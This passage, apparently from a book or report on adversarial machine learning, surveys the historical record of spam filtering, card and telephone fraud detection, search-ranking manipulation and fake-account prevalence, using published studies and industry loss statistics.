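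Other researchers also found that some tactics died out while others survived. In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb sorted 495 SpamAssassin tests by how often spam matched them over time. They classed 48% as extinct, 13% as coexisting with filters and 39% as more complicated. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages, mostly from 2003 to 2007, and got 51%, 31% and 18%. The two extinction figures are close but not directly comparable. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact method, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own definitions, which also counted a tactic as extinct if it had hardly appeared at all.

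### How quickly spammers react

One SpamAssassin rule still caught a good portion of spam a year after it became public, though it should have stopped working within weeks if spammers studied each new filter. The rule recognised one way of marking the boundaries between the parts of a message. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, a 2005 analysis by a SpamAssassin developer, reports that it matched 17% of the spam the project had collected since January 2004, and no legitimate mail. The rule appeared in the project's public source code in May 2004 and worked about equally well for the next four months. It declined slowly after its official release in September.

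The developer offered two guesses about why. Many spammers may have used pirated copies of bulk-mailing programs that they couldn't update. SpamAssassin may also have mattered less to them than the filters of a large provider such as AOL, which protected far more potential customers. The developer chose this one unusually successful rule to show that rules can last.

The replay by Guerra and colleagues suggests that such inertia was widespread. They sorted the archive into four groups according to which filter versions caught each message. One group was "classical" spam, which most versions caught, and another was spam that only the two latest versions caught reliably. Together, these groups made up nearly 70% of spam in 2010, and the version from January 2007 caught at least 98% of each. Most spammers were therefore still sending messages that a free, three-year-old filter could catch. Guerra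 and colleagues also name old software as a likely reason, though some spammers may have believed that the old methods still worked.

These findings suggest that the people who write spamming software may follow filters closely and fix the flaws that give their customers away, while many customers keep using old copies. How quickly a tactic declined would then depend mainly on how fast customers replaced their software. This would explain both the extinctions and the slow fading of the published rule, but the archives don't identify the software behind each message, so nobody can use them to test the explanation directly.

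Another early analysis found that spam changed slowly. In 2004, Terry Sullivan summarised the SpamAssassin results for a small collection of spam with two statistical dimensions. Guerra and colleagues report that the dimension that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information and the one that changed captured 16%. Juntunen (2004), who had supplied the messages, told other filter developers that spam "changes a lot more slowly than common thought suggests".

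Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained a filter on each year's spam and tested it on other years between 2000 and 2016. The filter from 2000 quickly lost accuracy, but those from 2005, 2010 and 2015 remained highly accurate on nearly all the other years. However, all the legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron and was at least a decade older than the latest spam. A filter could therefore do well by recognising Enron's office correspondence, or by treating newer ways of encoding text as a sign of spam, without learning anything lasting about spammers.

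Old tactics may also come back. SpamAssassin's developers delete rules that no longer seem useful, and Guerra and colleagues found a rise during 2010 in spam that the 2007 rules matched better than the 2009 rules did. They suggest that spammers had noticed the gap and returned to an old method. This resembles the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, where the spammer went back to words that the filter had again begun to treat as signs of legitimate email. Guerra and colleagues propose combining old filters with new ones, much as the banks in Shekhtman and Dean's model stopped their cycle by keeping old data.

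An undergraduate project, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had not changed substantially in two years, although both the filter and the spam had. The filter stayed equally effective only because volunteers kept rewriting its rules. Of the 655 rules in the 2002 version that Guerra and colleagues used, fewer than half were still in the 2003 version.

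### Spam sent and spam delivered

Most figures for spam volume measure what spammers send, not what reaches people's inboxes, and the two can move in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam, but the harmful impact of unsolicited messages is diminishing for them* (2005) cites figures from the filtering company MessageLabs showing that spam rose from 40% of email in 2003 to 73% in 2004. Over about the same period, the share of American email users who said spam made being online unpleasant or annoying fell from 77% to 67%, and the share who said it had made them use email less fell from 29% to 22%. Better filters could explain these declines, but so could people getting used to spam. More users still reported an increase in spam than a decrease.

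Spam's share of email also understates growth in the number of spam messages. For every 100 legitimate messages, a spam share of 40% means 67 spam messages, a share of 73% means 270 and a share of 90% means 900. At a 40% share, a filter that catches 90% of spam lets about 7 messages through. To keep that number at about 7, it must catch 97.5% of spam at a 73% share and 99.3% at a 90% share. An inbox can therefore look the same from year to year while spammers send far more messages and the filter becomes far more accurate.

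Better filters can increase the volume of spam sent. If a filter improves from catching 90% of spam to 99%, only a tenth as many messages reach readers, so a spammer who wants the same number of customers must send ten times as many. Graham expected falling response rates to drive spammers out of business, but they sent more spam for several years after the prediction. Graham estimated that they already survived on at most 15 responses per million messages, because sending cost them almost nothing.

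Estimates of spam's share of email also differ between companies. eWeek's *More Evidence Spam Has Peaked* reports that in 2004 one company's figure had levelled off at about 67%, while MessageLabs' peaked at 94.5% in July and then flattened at around 80%. The companies had different customers and no common definition of spam. The share can vary widely within a year, too. In 2006, according to Kaspersky, spam usually made up 70% to 80% of email on the Russian internet, but it ranged from 44% on one day in early January to 91% on one in late November. Kaspersky's worldwide estimates for 2021 to 2024 are lower, between 45% and 49% each year.

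Less is public about the spam that gets through. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, engineers at Google, called spam filtering "a success story of real-world machine learning" and wrote that Gmail identified the overwhelming majority of spam. Google has since said that Gmail blocks over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. A provider can calculate such a figure only from the spam that its filter or users recognise. Even if the figure is right, missing 0.1% of billions of messages a day would let millions through.

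### What changed besides the filters

Spammers depend on computers and networks as well as on wording, and changes to that infrastructure can affect spam more suddenly than retraining filters does. Fawcett describes how, in 2002, many badly protected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China. Spammers sent so much spam through them that some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain countries.

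Later, spammers relied on *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that one operator controls. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California whose servers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, then recovered within months as the operators found new hosts. Retraining can't explain either change. Anyone comparing filters before and after the shutdown would have seen less spam in inboxes even if no filter had improved.

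Providers also made it harder to lie about who sent a message. Most of the spam in Wang and colleagues' archive had a forged sender address, often at a familiar service such as Yahoo or Hotmail. *Sender authentication* lets the receiving server check whether the domain in the address authorised the message. Google and Yahoo began to require it from bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer email services in May 2025. Google reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024.

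A spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly, so authentication doesn't show that a message is wanted. But authentication lets a filter rate senders by their past behaviour, and a good reputation takes longer to acquire than a list of innocent words. In strategic classification terms, the filter now uses a feature that is harder to fake.

### Spam written by language models

Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that spammers could use a language model to turn a list of innocent words into plausible sentences. Spammers now have such models. Researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote about half of the spam Barracuda detected in April 2025, up from very little before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their estimate was only 14% for emails in which the sender impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

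These estimates come from software that detects machine-written text, sometimes wrongly, and they cover only messages that Barracuda caught. They show that spammers have adopted language models, but not that the models get more spam delivered. Spammers may use the models to save time or write better English. Many spammers similarly kept old mailing programs because they were cheap and easy to use.

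A language model can reword every copy of a spam message, which makes it harder for a filter to learn from repeated phrases. Rewording doesn't change the link that the reader must click or the sending server's reputation. To find out whether language models help spam get past filters, a provider could check whether model-written messages make up a larger share of the spam that users report in their inboxes than of the spam that its filter blocks.

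## The record of telephone and payment fraud

Email users can report spam as soon as they see it, but a bank may wait weeks to learn that a card payment was fraudulent. Fraud detectors retrain on labels that are few and unrepresentative as well as late. The financial record of fraud is still better than that of spam, because every successful fraud costs somebody a definite sum. Trade bodies and regulators have published these sums for more than twenty years, during which new defences closed off several kinds of fraud.

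### How a card-fraud detector learns

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a detector modelled on one that their industrial partner used every day to check European card payments. It works in five stages:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
2. Simple rules, which investigators write by hand, refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent.
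3. The system authorises the remaining payments and compares each one with the cardholder's history, such as their usual spending and the location of their last purchases.
4. More hand-written rules and a trained model give each authorised payment a risk score.
5. Investigators phone the holders of the cards with the highest scores. If a payment turns out to be fraudulent, they block the card.

Because the model scores payments after authorisation, it can't stop the first fraudulent payment on a card, but it can prevent later ones.

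The investigators' findings become new labels, and the company typically retrains the model on them at the end of each day. There are very few of these labels. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues' *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015) used records from late 2013 with about 160,000 payments a day, of which about 304 were fraudulent. It assumed investigators could check 100 alerts a day. The company learns of other frauds only when customers notice and report them. After a fixed period, perhaps a month, it labels every undisputed payment as genuine. Some of these labels are wrong, because customers don't notice every fraud.

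### Separate models for quick and slow labels

Investigators check only payments with high risk scores, so their labels help a model tell fraud from genuine payments that look like fraud. The slow labels mostly describe ordinary shopping. If the company pools all the labels, the slow ones overwhelm the quick ones. In the 2015 study, a week of alerts produced 700 quick labels, while the slow labels covered more than 2.5 million payments.

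Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one model on the quick labels and another on the slow ones, then averaged the two estimates of the probability of fraud. They compared this with a single model trained on the pooled labels, and measured the share of alerts that were really fraud:

| Study and payments | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 study, payments from 2013 | 56% | 70% |
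| 2018 study, payments from 2013 | 54% | 75% |
| 2018 study, payments from 2014–15 | 61% | 77% |

These figures count payments, and a thief often uses the same card several times. Counting cards gives lower figures. In the 2014–15 records, 37 of every 100 cards that investigators would have checked were compromised when there were two models, and 25 when there was one.

The two models also beat one that was given the correct label for every payment of the past week, information no company would have. Only 63% of that model's alerts were fraud. It was better at ranking all payments by risk, but investigators see only the top of the list, where the quick labels are most useful. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard statistical correction for unrepresentative data, which gives more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators rarely check. The correction made the alerts worse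 because it reduced the influence of the most suspicious cases.

The 2018 study also gives a rough idea of how fast fraud changes. Over ten months of 2014–15, a model trained only once found 23 compromised cards per 100 checks, while one retrained every day on labels at least 15 days old found 24. In the shorter 2013 records, the figures were 20 and 24. Fresher labels made more difference than retraining on old ones. In a test with a one-week delay, a model with the latest week's labels found 30 compromised cards per 100 checks in 2014–15, compared with 25 for a model whose labels were a week old. This may be because single attacks last only days, so recent labels help detect them, while the general mix of fraud changes slowly, as spam did.

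Some of the change came from cardholders rather than thieves. In the 2013 records, the detectors became less precise in December, which Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attributed to cardholders shopping differently before Christmas.

Both studies test detectors on records of past payments. The thieves in those records were responding to the detector in use at the time, so the tests can't show how they would have responded to a better one.

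### When a company blocks a payment

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem from inside the travel site Booking.com. Like a bank that refuses a loan, a company that blocks a payment never learns whether it was right, because the card's owner has no completed payment to dispute.

The company must then decide how to handle blocked payments when it next retrains the model. If it labels them as fraud, the model learns to repeat its own mistakes, like the one in Xie and Zhang's study. If it leaves them out, the training data lack the evidence that was the reason for blocking them. For example, if a shop blocks all large orders from new accounts, after some months its recent data contain no fraud of this kind, and a retrained model may no longer treat such orders as risky.

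Tax and colleagues report that fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to check whether a company still catches them, so fraudsters may be well placed to notice when it doesn't. If the company has forgotten an old method, that method works again until enough complaints arrive. The result would be a cycle like the one in Dalvi and colleagues' spam simulation.

A company can avoid this by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. For example, a shop that blocks 10,000 payments a month, worth $100 each on average, might let 100 of them through. If 80 turn out to be fraudulent, the test costs about $8,000. The shop can then estimate that about 2,000 of the 10,000 payments came from honest customers, although with a sample of only 100 the true number could easily be anywhere from 1,200 to 2,800. Tax and colleagues say that many online businesses use such control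 groups for similar problems, but that deliberately letting fraud through is expensive.

They also report that fraudsters usually shift gradually from methods that fail to methods that succeed, much as strategies spread in the replicator equation. When investigators spot a new method, they write a rule to catch it until the model has learned to detect it. Changes to a company's other defences can also change the data its payment model receives. If the company improves its login checks, for example, different fraudsters reach the payment page, even though nobody has changed tactics.

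But this is a general description from practitioners, without measurements. Tax and colleagues write that there is "limited insight into how fraudsters respond" and adapt their attacks. A fraudster can influence a model's features only by using the website, whereas most theories assume that fraudsters can set the features directly. Nobody has a good way to list the untried attacks that a website would allow.

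### Cloned mobile phones

Telephone companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. An analogue mobile phone identified itself by broadcasting two numbers without encryption. A thief with a cheap receiver could record them and program them into another phone. Calls from this *clone* then appeared on the victim's bill. Cloning cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The victim kept using the original phone, so a detector had to pick out a stranger's calls from among the customer's own. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997), Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost built a system that did this in three steps. First, a program compared calls from cloned phones with legitimate calls on the same accounts to find patterns that suggested fraud, such as calls made at night from the Bronx. Second, the system measured how often each customer normally made such calls, so that it could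 flag a sudden increase without flagging a Bronx resident who often phoned at night. Third, another program learned how much weight to give each warning.

The system correctly classified 92% of account-days (one day's calls on one account), compared with 90% for the best detector that experts had built by hand. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 80%. At $5 for each false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of fraudulent calls, the system's mistakes cost about 18% less than those of the experts' detector.

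They called the system adaptive because a company could rerun all three steps when fraud changed. They tested this only by varying how common fraud was and letting the system adjust its alarm threshold. They had no data on thieves who were trying to avoid that detector.

Companies largely defeated cloning with handsets, introduced in the second half of the 1990s, that contain a secret key and never transmit it. The network sends the handset a random number, and the handset uses the key to calculate a reply. A thief who records the reply gains nothing, because the network will send a different number next time. Companies then became more concerned with *subscription fraud*, in which someone opens an account under a false identity and never pays. A detector that looks for sudden changes in a customer's calls is of little use against this, because a fraudulent account has no honest history to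 compare with.

### From copied cards to stolen card numbers

Card companies adopted learned detectors at about the same time. In 1994, Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly reported testing a neural network at Mellon Bank in the United States. They ran it on two months of account activity that it had not seen in training. The network found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's hand-written rules, with one-twentieth as many false alarms.

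The cards themselves remained easy to copy, because a magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment. A chip instead calculates a new code each time, on the same principle as the authenticated phone. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. The card industry's own figures show what happened to losses, in millions of pounds:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
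|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards | 114 | 54 | 50 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Card details used online, by phone or by post | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| All card fraud, including other types | 505 | 610 | 341 |

Losses on lost or stolen cards halved by 2008, since a thief now needed the PIN. Losses from the remote use of card details, known as *card-not-present* fraud, more than doubled. This looks like displacement, but online shopping was also growing fast, so remote fraud would probably have risen even without chips.

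Counterfeit cards provide clearer evidence. British cards still had a magnetic stripe so they would work abroad, and criminals copied it onto counterfeit cards that they used in countries without chip terminals. Fraud in British shops fell from £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008, while fraud abroad on British cards rose from £93 million to £230 million. Counterfeiting shrank only later, as more countries adopted chips.

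The United States switched to chip cards about ten years after Britain. According to the Federal Reserve, fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the combined total increased.

The next major defence dealt with remote payments. European law now requires *strong customer authentication* for many of them: customers must prove their identity in two different ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. As companies introduced it, card-not-present fraud fell by 12% in 2021, according to the European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*. Counterfeit fraud fell by 37% in 2020 and by a further 42% in 2021.

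Card fraud has since remained highest where the new checks are weakest. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the ECB and the European Banking Authority (EBA), covers the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbours). In 2024, the fraud rate was about 13 times higher for remote card payments than for in-person ones. It was about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the area, where authentication may not be compulsory, than for domestic payments.

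Losses through an old channel can also rise again. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) reports that British losses on lost or stolen cards were £111.7 million in 2024, close to their level before chip cards. Total British card fraud losses were £594.9 million in 2025, also close to the 2008 figure of £610 million. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since losses fell to £341 million and then rose to more than £670 million between those years. Meanwhile, the card-not-present share grew from 54% to 71%.

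### Scams that customers authorise

Chips and passcodes help to show that the right person is making a payment, but not whether a criminal has persuaded that person to pay. In an *authorised push payment* scam, the victim might transfer money for goods that don't exist or to someone who claims to be from the bank. The victim uses their own phone at home and passes every security check, so the bank can't detect the scam by looking for an unfamiliar device or location. Labels may also arrive even later than for card fraud, because someone who has put money into a fake investment may not find out for months. By then the bank may have labelled the payment as genuine.

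Some criminals combine the two approaches. According to FF News, British banks say criminals trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to add the victim's card to a digital wallet and spend from it.

In Britain, scams are growing while other payment fraud falls. The figures come from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, as Payment Expert (2026) reports for 2025 and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) for the first half of 2026. The changes are from the same period a year earlier:

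| Type of fraud | 2025 | Change | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £703.4m | −5% | £343.5m | −2% |
| Authorised by the victim | £576.4m | +19% | £316.0m | +22% |
| Total | £1.28bn | +4% | £659.5m | +8% |

Displacement can explain only part of the rise in authorised losses. In 2025, unauthorised losses fell by about £37 million and authorised losses rose by about £92 million, so even if all the unauthorised fraud that disappeared had become authorised fraud, most of the increase would have come from elsewhere. Scam victims lost £583.2 million in 2021, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Losses then fell before rising again, and if the second half of 2026 is as bad as the first, the year's total will exceed that of 2021.

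UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that losses to criminals who impersonated banks, company bosses or suppliers fell to record lows in 2025, while losses from fake sales, investments and romances reached record highs. UK Finance credits the falls to the banks' prevention work and customer education. It also argues that technology companies should help pay for fraud because two-thirds of authorised scams start online, so it has an interest in crediting the banks. But the pattern fits with criminals moving to stories that banks find harder to recognise.

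The same shift has happened across Europe. Transfers that payers were tricked into making accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024, while the total value rose by 24% to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that losses from deception grew by about €540 million, while losses from other transfer fraud fell by about €55 million. EBA (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that deception will need new defences.

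### Loss rates over the long run

Total losses depend partly on how much people spend, so analysts often divide losses by the value of all payments. The trade newsletter Nilson Report estimates this rate for cards worldwide. Its *Issue 1276* (2024) puts the rate at 6.58 cents per $100 in 2023, and its *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026) puts it at 6.4 cents in 2024 and forecasts a further fall in 2025.

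Australia's fraud rate rose from 70.2 cents per $1,000 in 2023 to 78.8 cents in 2024, according to AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024*. In the year to June 2025 the rate was 71.8 cents, down from 77.6 cents a year earlier. The table below converts the main series to the same scale and adds older figures from the same industry bodies and the ECB.

| Payments covered | Loss per 100 units of local currency |
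|---|---|
| Cards worldwide | 5.2 cents (2012), 7.2 (2016), 6.6 (2021), 6.8 (2022), 6.6 (2023), 6.4 (2024) |
| British cards | 12.4 pence (2008), 6.1 (2011), 7.5 (2019) |
| European cards | 4.8 cents (2008), 3.6 (2019), 2.8 (2021) |
| Australian cards | 7.0 cents (2023), 7.9 (2024), 7.2 (year to June 2025) |
| All payments in the European Economic Area | about 0.2 cents (2022 to 2024) |

None of the card series shows losses that keep growing as a share of spending, or that disappear. The worldwide rate rose by more than a third between 2012 and 2016 and has since fallen gradually. The European rate, which the ECB collected from card companies, fell by about 40% between 2008 and 2021. Newer EBA and ECB data show a higher card rate, 3.3 cents per €100 in 2024, but they were collected differently, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that fraud rose.

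Worldwide card fraud losses rose from $33.45 billion in 2022 to $33.83 billion in 2023, but fell as a share of card payments and withdrawals, which grew from $49.149 trillion to $51.435 trillion.

- In 2022, the rate was 33.45 ÷ 49,149, or 6.81 cents per $100.
- In 2023, it was 33.83 ÷ 51,435, or 6.58 cents per $100.

Losses grew by 1.1%, while spending grew by 4.7%. If the loss rate had stayed at 6.81 cents, losses in 2023 would have been about $35.0 billion. The card industry could therefore say it had avoided $1.2 billion of losses, even though criminals took $380 million more than the year before.

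Within the average, the rate for American cards rose slightly, from 10.99 to 11.01 cents, while the rate elsewhere fell from 5.40 to 5.08. American cards accounted for a quarter of spending but 42% of losses. Nilson Report blames this partly on American online shops, most of which don't use the extra identity check common in Europe.

Both measures fell in 2024. Losses dropped 1.2% to $33.41 billion, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026).

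The European rate for all payments is much less informative. Losses rose from €3.4 billion in 2022, according to The Paypers, to €3.5 billion in 2023 and €4.2 billion in 2024, while the published rate stayed at about 0.002%. But rounding would hide an increase of almost a fifth, since 0.0016% and 0.0019% both round to 0.002%.

Bank transfers also make up most of the total, and many of them are large payments between businesses. The average transfer in 2024 was €5,370, compared with about €36 for the average card payment. The published rates imply that cards made up less than 3% of the value of all payments but almost a third of the fraud. The overall fraud rate might therefore still round to 0.002% even if card fraud doubled.

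The fraud rate can rise or fall depending on whether analysts count money or payments. Between early 2022 and late 2024, instant bank transfers in the EU countries with complete data grew by 74% in value and 98% in number, while fraudulent ones grew by 59% in value and 175% in number. The fraud rate therefore fell by about 9% in money but rose by about 39% in number of payments, because criminals were taking smaller sums from many more people.

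Comparisons between years also need care because organisations revise old figures. In 2025, UK Finance put British losses for 2024 at £1.17 billion, the same as for 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. A year later, UK Finance reported losses of £1.28 billion for 2025, a rise of 4%, which implies that it had raised the 2024 figure to about £1.23 billion. Comparing the two headline figures would give a rise of 9%.

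### What a flat rate can hide

A fraud loss rate doesn't include the money spent to keep it from rising. If a bank keeps losing 6 cents per $100 while its prevention spending doubles from 2 cents to 4, its total cost of fraud rises by a quarter, but its loss rate stays the same. PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) reports that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention while their losses continue to rise.

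Attempted fraud can also grow without losses rising, just as spam grew while filters improved. British banks say they stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, up 11%. Adding the losses to that figure puts total attempts at about £2.4 billion, around 6% more than in 2024, although losses fell by 5%. The estimate is uncertain because banks can't confirm that every payment they blocked was fraudulent, and they may count a thief who tries again after a refusal more than once.

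Honest customers are also harmed when a company wrongly declines their payments. Suppose a shop receives a million honest orders and 5,000 fraudulent ones a year. It blocks 80% of the fraudulent orders and 1% of the honest ones. The next year, fraudulent orders double, and the shop makes its model stricter, so it blocks 90% of the fraudulent orders and 3% of the honest ones. In both years, 1,000 fraudulent orders succeed, but the number of honest orders the shop blocks rises from 10,000 to 30,000. This harm is a form of social cost, and published fraud statistics don't include it.

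The shop may also have chosen its loss rate. If the goods in a $100 order cost the shop $80, it gains $20 from an honest customer and loses $80 to a thief, so it makes money on average by accepting any order with less than a 20% chance of fraud. A company selling $100 software that costs $5 to supply could accept orders with up to a 95% chance of fraud if it ignored penalties from card companies and complaints from cardholders. The loss rate may stay steady just because the company's costs and margins have not changed, even if fraudsters and detectors have both improved a great deal.

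A flat or falling rate can also mean that fraud has moved somewhere the statistic doesn't cover. Nilson's figures include only cards, so they would improve if criminals stopped using stolen card numbers and persuaded the same victims to make bank transfers instead. The payment company Adyen similarly says that an overall decline in payment crime in its own data hides a shift to misuse by ordinary consumers, which is harder to spot (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*). Some customers, for example, buy something and then falsely claim that they didn't. These false claims also corrupt the detector's training data, because each one labels an honest-looking purchase as fraud.

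Those who decide how much fraud to tolerate may not bear the losses. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, but only 38% of those from card fraud. Banks there therefore have less financial reason to stop a fraudulent transfer than a fraudulent card payment of the same size.

Britain changed this balance in October 2024 by requiring banks to reimburse most victims of authorised scams. In the first year, banks repaid 88% of the losses that the rules cover. The requirement gives them a stronger reason to delay or refuse suspicious transfers. Losses still rose in 2025 and again in early 2026, and UK Finance says that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". Without a comparable country that kept the old rules, it is hard to tell whether losses would otherwise have risen faster.

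## The record of search, social platforms and AI-written text

Fraud produces losses that someone can add up, but no financial record shows the damage when a search engine ranks a poor page too highly or a teacher mistakes an AI-written essay for a student's. Researchers have to measure that damage from outside by repeating the same searches, sampling accounts, or testing detectors on texts whose authors they know.

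### Product reviews and Google's ranking updates

Website owners have manipulated search rankings since the 1990s. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) sorts their methods into those that exploit a page's wording, those that exploit the links between pages, and those that hide a page's real content. Milder forms of search engine optimisation are ordinary business practice and can help people find good pages. Product reviewers have an incentive to manipulate rankings because many reviews contain *affiliate links*, which earn the reviewer a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something.

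In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly ran the same 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They recorded the top 20 results for each search once in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during that period, several of them aimed at unhelpful pages or product reviews.

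Affiliate links appeared on 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's, but on 2.35% of pages in a large sample of the web. Part of this gap is expected, since people who search for reviews should get reviews. But for the same searches, affiliate links appeared on just 18% of results from a simple research search engine, which nobody has a reason to manipulate. On average, pages nearer the top of the commercial results also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text.

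To see whether Google's updates worked, Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages. On Google it dropped sharply after September 2022, again after an update in February 2023, and slightly in April. Several spam sites disappeared altogether. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly recovered. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effects mostly short-lived but don't say how long they lasted. The drops were at most about five months apart, so each update's effect was already fading within months. The timing of the largest drop is uncertain because they collected no results between 24 August and 26 October 2022, and Google released two relevant updates during that gap.

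Despite these recoveries, Google showed somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start. Bing started out worse but improved more. The number of links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Bing says little about its updates, so the cause is unclear. The drop may have come from a deliberate crackdown, or it may have been a side effect of Google's updates, if spam sites shut down once they lost their visitors from Google. The second explanation would be the reverse of displacement, because one operator's defences would have protected another.

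However, text became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines. Some sites started as apparently genuine review pages and later switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the most frequent sites, which suggests that adding a cheap review section to a respected magazine is a profitable way to rank well.

Search results can also change a great deal without getting better or worse. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) ran the same set of Google searches in October 2023 and March 2024. On average, only 36% of the pages from the first round still appeared in the second. Google completed three general updates and two spam updates during the study, but the average quality of the websites hardly changed. An optimiser whose page vanished would have seen a large change that a typical user might not have noticed.

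*Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) counted advertisements for illicit goods and services that criminals had planted in search results. Between November 2022 and November 2023, the number fell by about a quarter on Google, from 6.9 million to 5.1 million, and from 458,710 to 672 on Bing. But the number of different contacts in the Google advertisements rose by more than half, from 20,224 to 31,981, so whether the problem on Google shrank or grew depends on the measure used.

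Such measurements may become harder for outsiders. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has been sending altered results since September 2026 to suspected *rank trackers*, programs that record search positions for website owners. One tracker found altered results on 8% of its pages, and the optimisation company Ahrefs put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the tracker. False results deprive optimisers of feedback, much as blocking remote images did to spammers. They could also mislead researchers, who use similar programs.

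### Pages written for AI answers

Search engines increasingly answer questions themselves and cite a few pages as sources. An analysis of 68,879 Google searches, cited in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), found that only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. Publishers who lose these visitors want at least to be cited, and an industry now sells advice on how to achieve this, known as *generative engine optimization*.

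Some of the advice on getting cited by AI systems may be useless. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior* (2025) called structured page features a key determinant of whether an AI system cites a page. But Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, compared pages within the same website and found that FAQs, summary boxes, machine-readable labels and faster loading made no apparent difference. These features had seemed to help only in comparisons between websites, perhaps because well-known sites are more likely both to have them and to be cited for other reasons.

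Within a website, a title and paragraphs that matched the questions people ask did help a page get cited. Even so, page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while retrieval by ChatGPT's own search explained 32%. Before searching, the model turns the user's question into several queries and words them differently each time, so a publisher does better to cover the subject of the question than to aim for a fixed phrase. Publishers may do this by writing a more useful page or by producing hundreds of thin pages, one for every likely question.

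Researchers would need to follow the same questions across many updates, as Bevendorff and colleagues did for search, to find out whether AI answers will go through the same rounds of clean-up and recovery as product reviews did.

### Billions of removals and a flat share of fake accounts

Facebook's enforcement reports show that the number of accounts removed is a poor measure of how common fake accounts are. In the first quarter of 2018, the company removed 583 million fake accounts and estimated that 3% to 4% of its monthly users were fake. In the first quarter of 2019, it removed 2.2 billion, almost as many as it had monthly users, and estimated the fake share at 5%. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed about 1 billion and estimated the share at 3%.

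Removals are a total over a period, while *prevalence*, the share of active accounts that are fake, is measured at a single moment. Facebook says it catches most fake accounts within minutes of registration, before they can count as active users. The 2.2 billion removals in early 2019 come to about 24 million a day. If Facebook caught 99% of new fakes immediately and the remaining 1% survived an average of 490 days, about 120 million fake accounts would exist at any time, or 5% of 2.4 billion users.

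Under these invented survival figures, removals and prevalence can move independently. Suppose spammers double their registrations with crude automated attempts that Facebook stops at once. Removals nearly double, but prevalence stays at 5%. If spammers instead keep registrations constant but learn to make the surviving accounts last twice as long, prevalence eventually doubles, while removals dip and then return to their old level. Only the second change harms users, but it would look like a temporary improvement on a chart of removals.

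Like spam figures, prevalence leaves out whatever the company fails to recognise. In 2017, Stefano Cresci and colleagues showed Twitter accounts to volunteers and asked which were automated. The volunteers recognised 91% of older spam bots but only 24% of newer ones, which had promoted a political candidate, mobile apps and Amazon products. The newer bots had convincing profiles and mixed their advertising with ordinary posts. If a platform's reviewers are no better than these volunteers, its prevalence estimate could stay flat or fall as the fakes improve.

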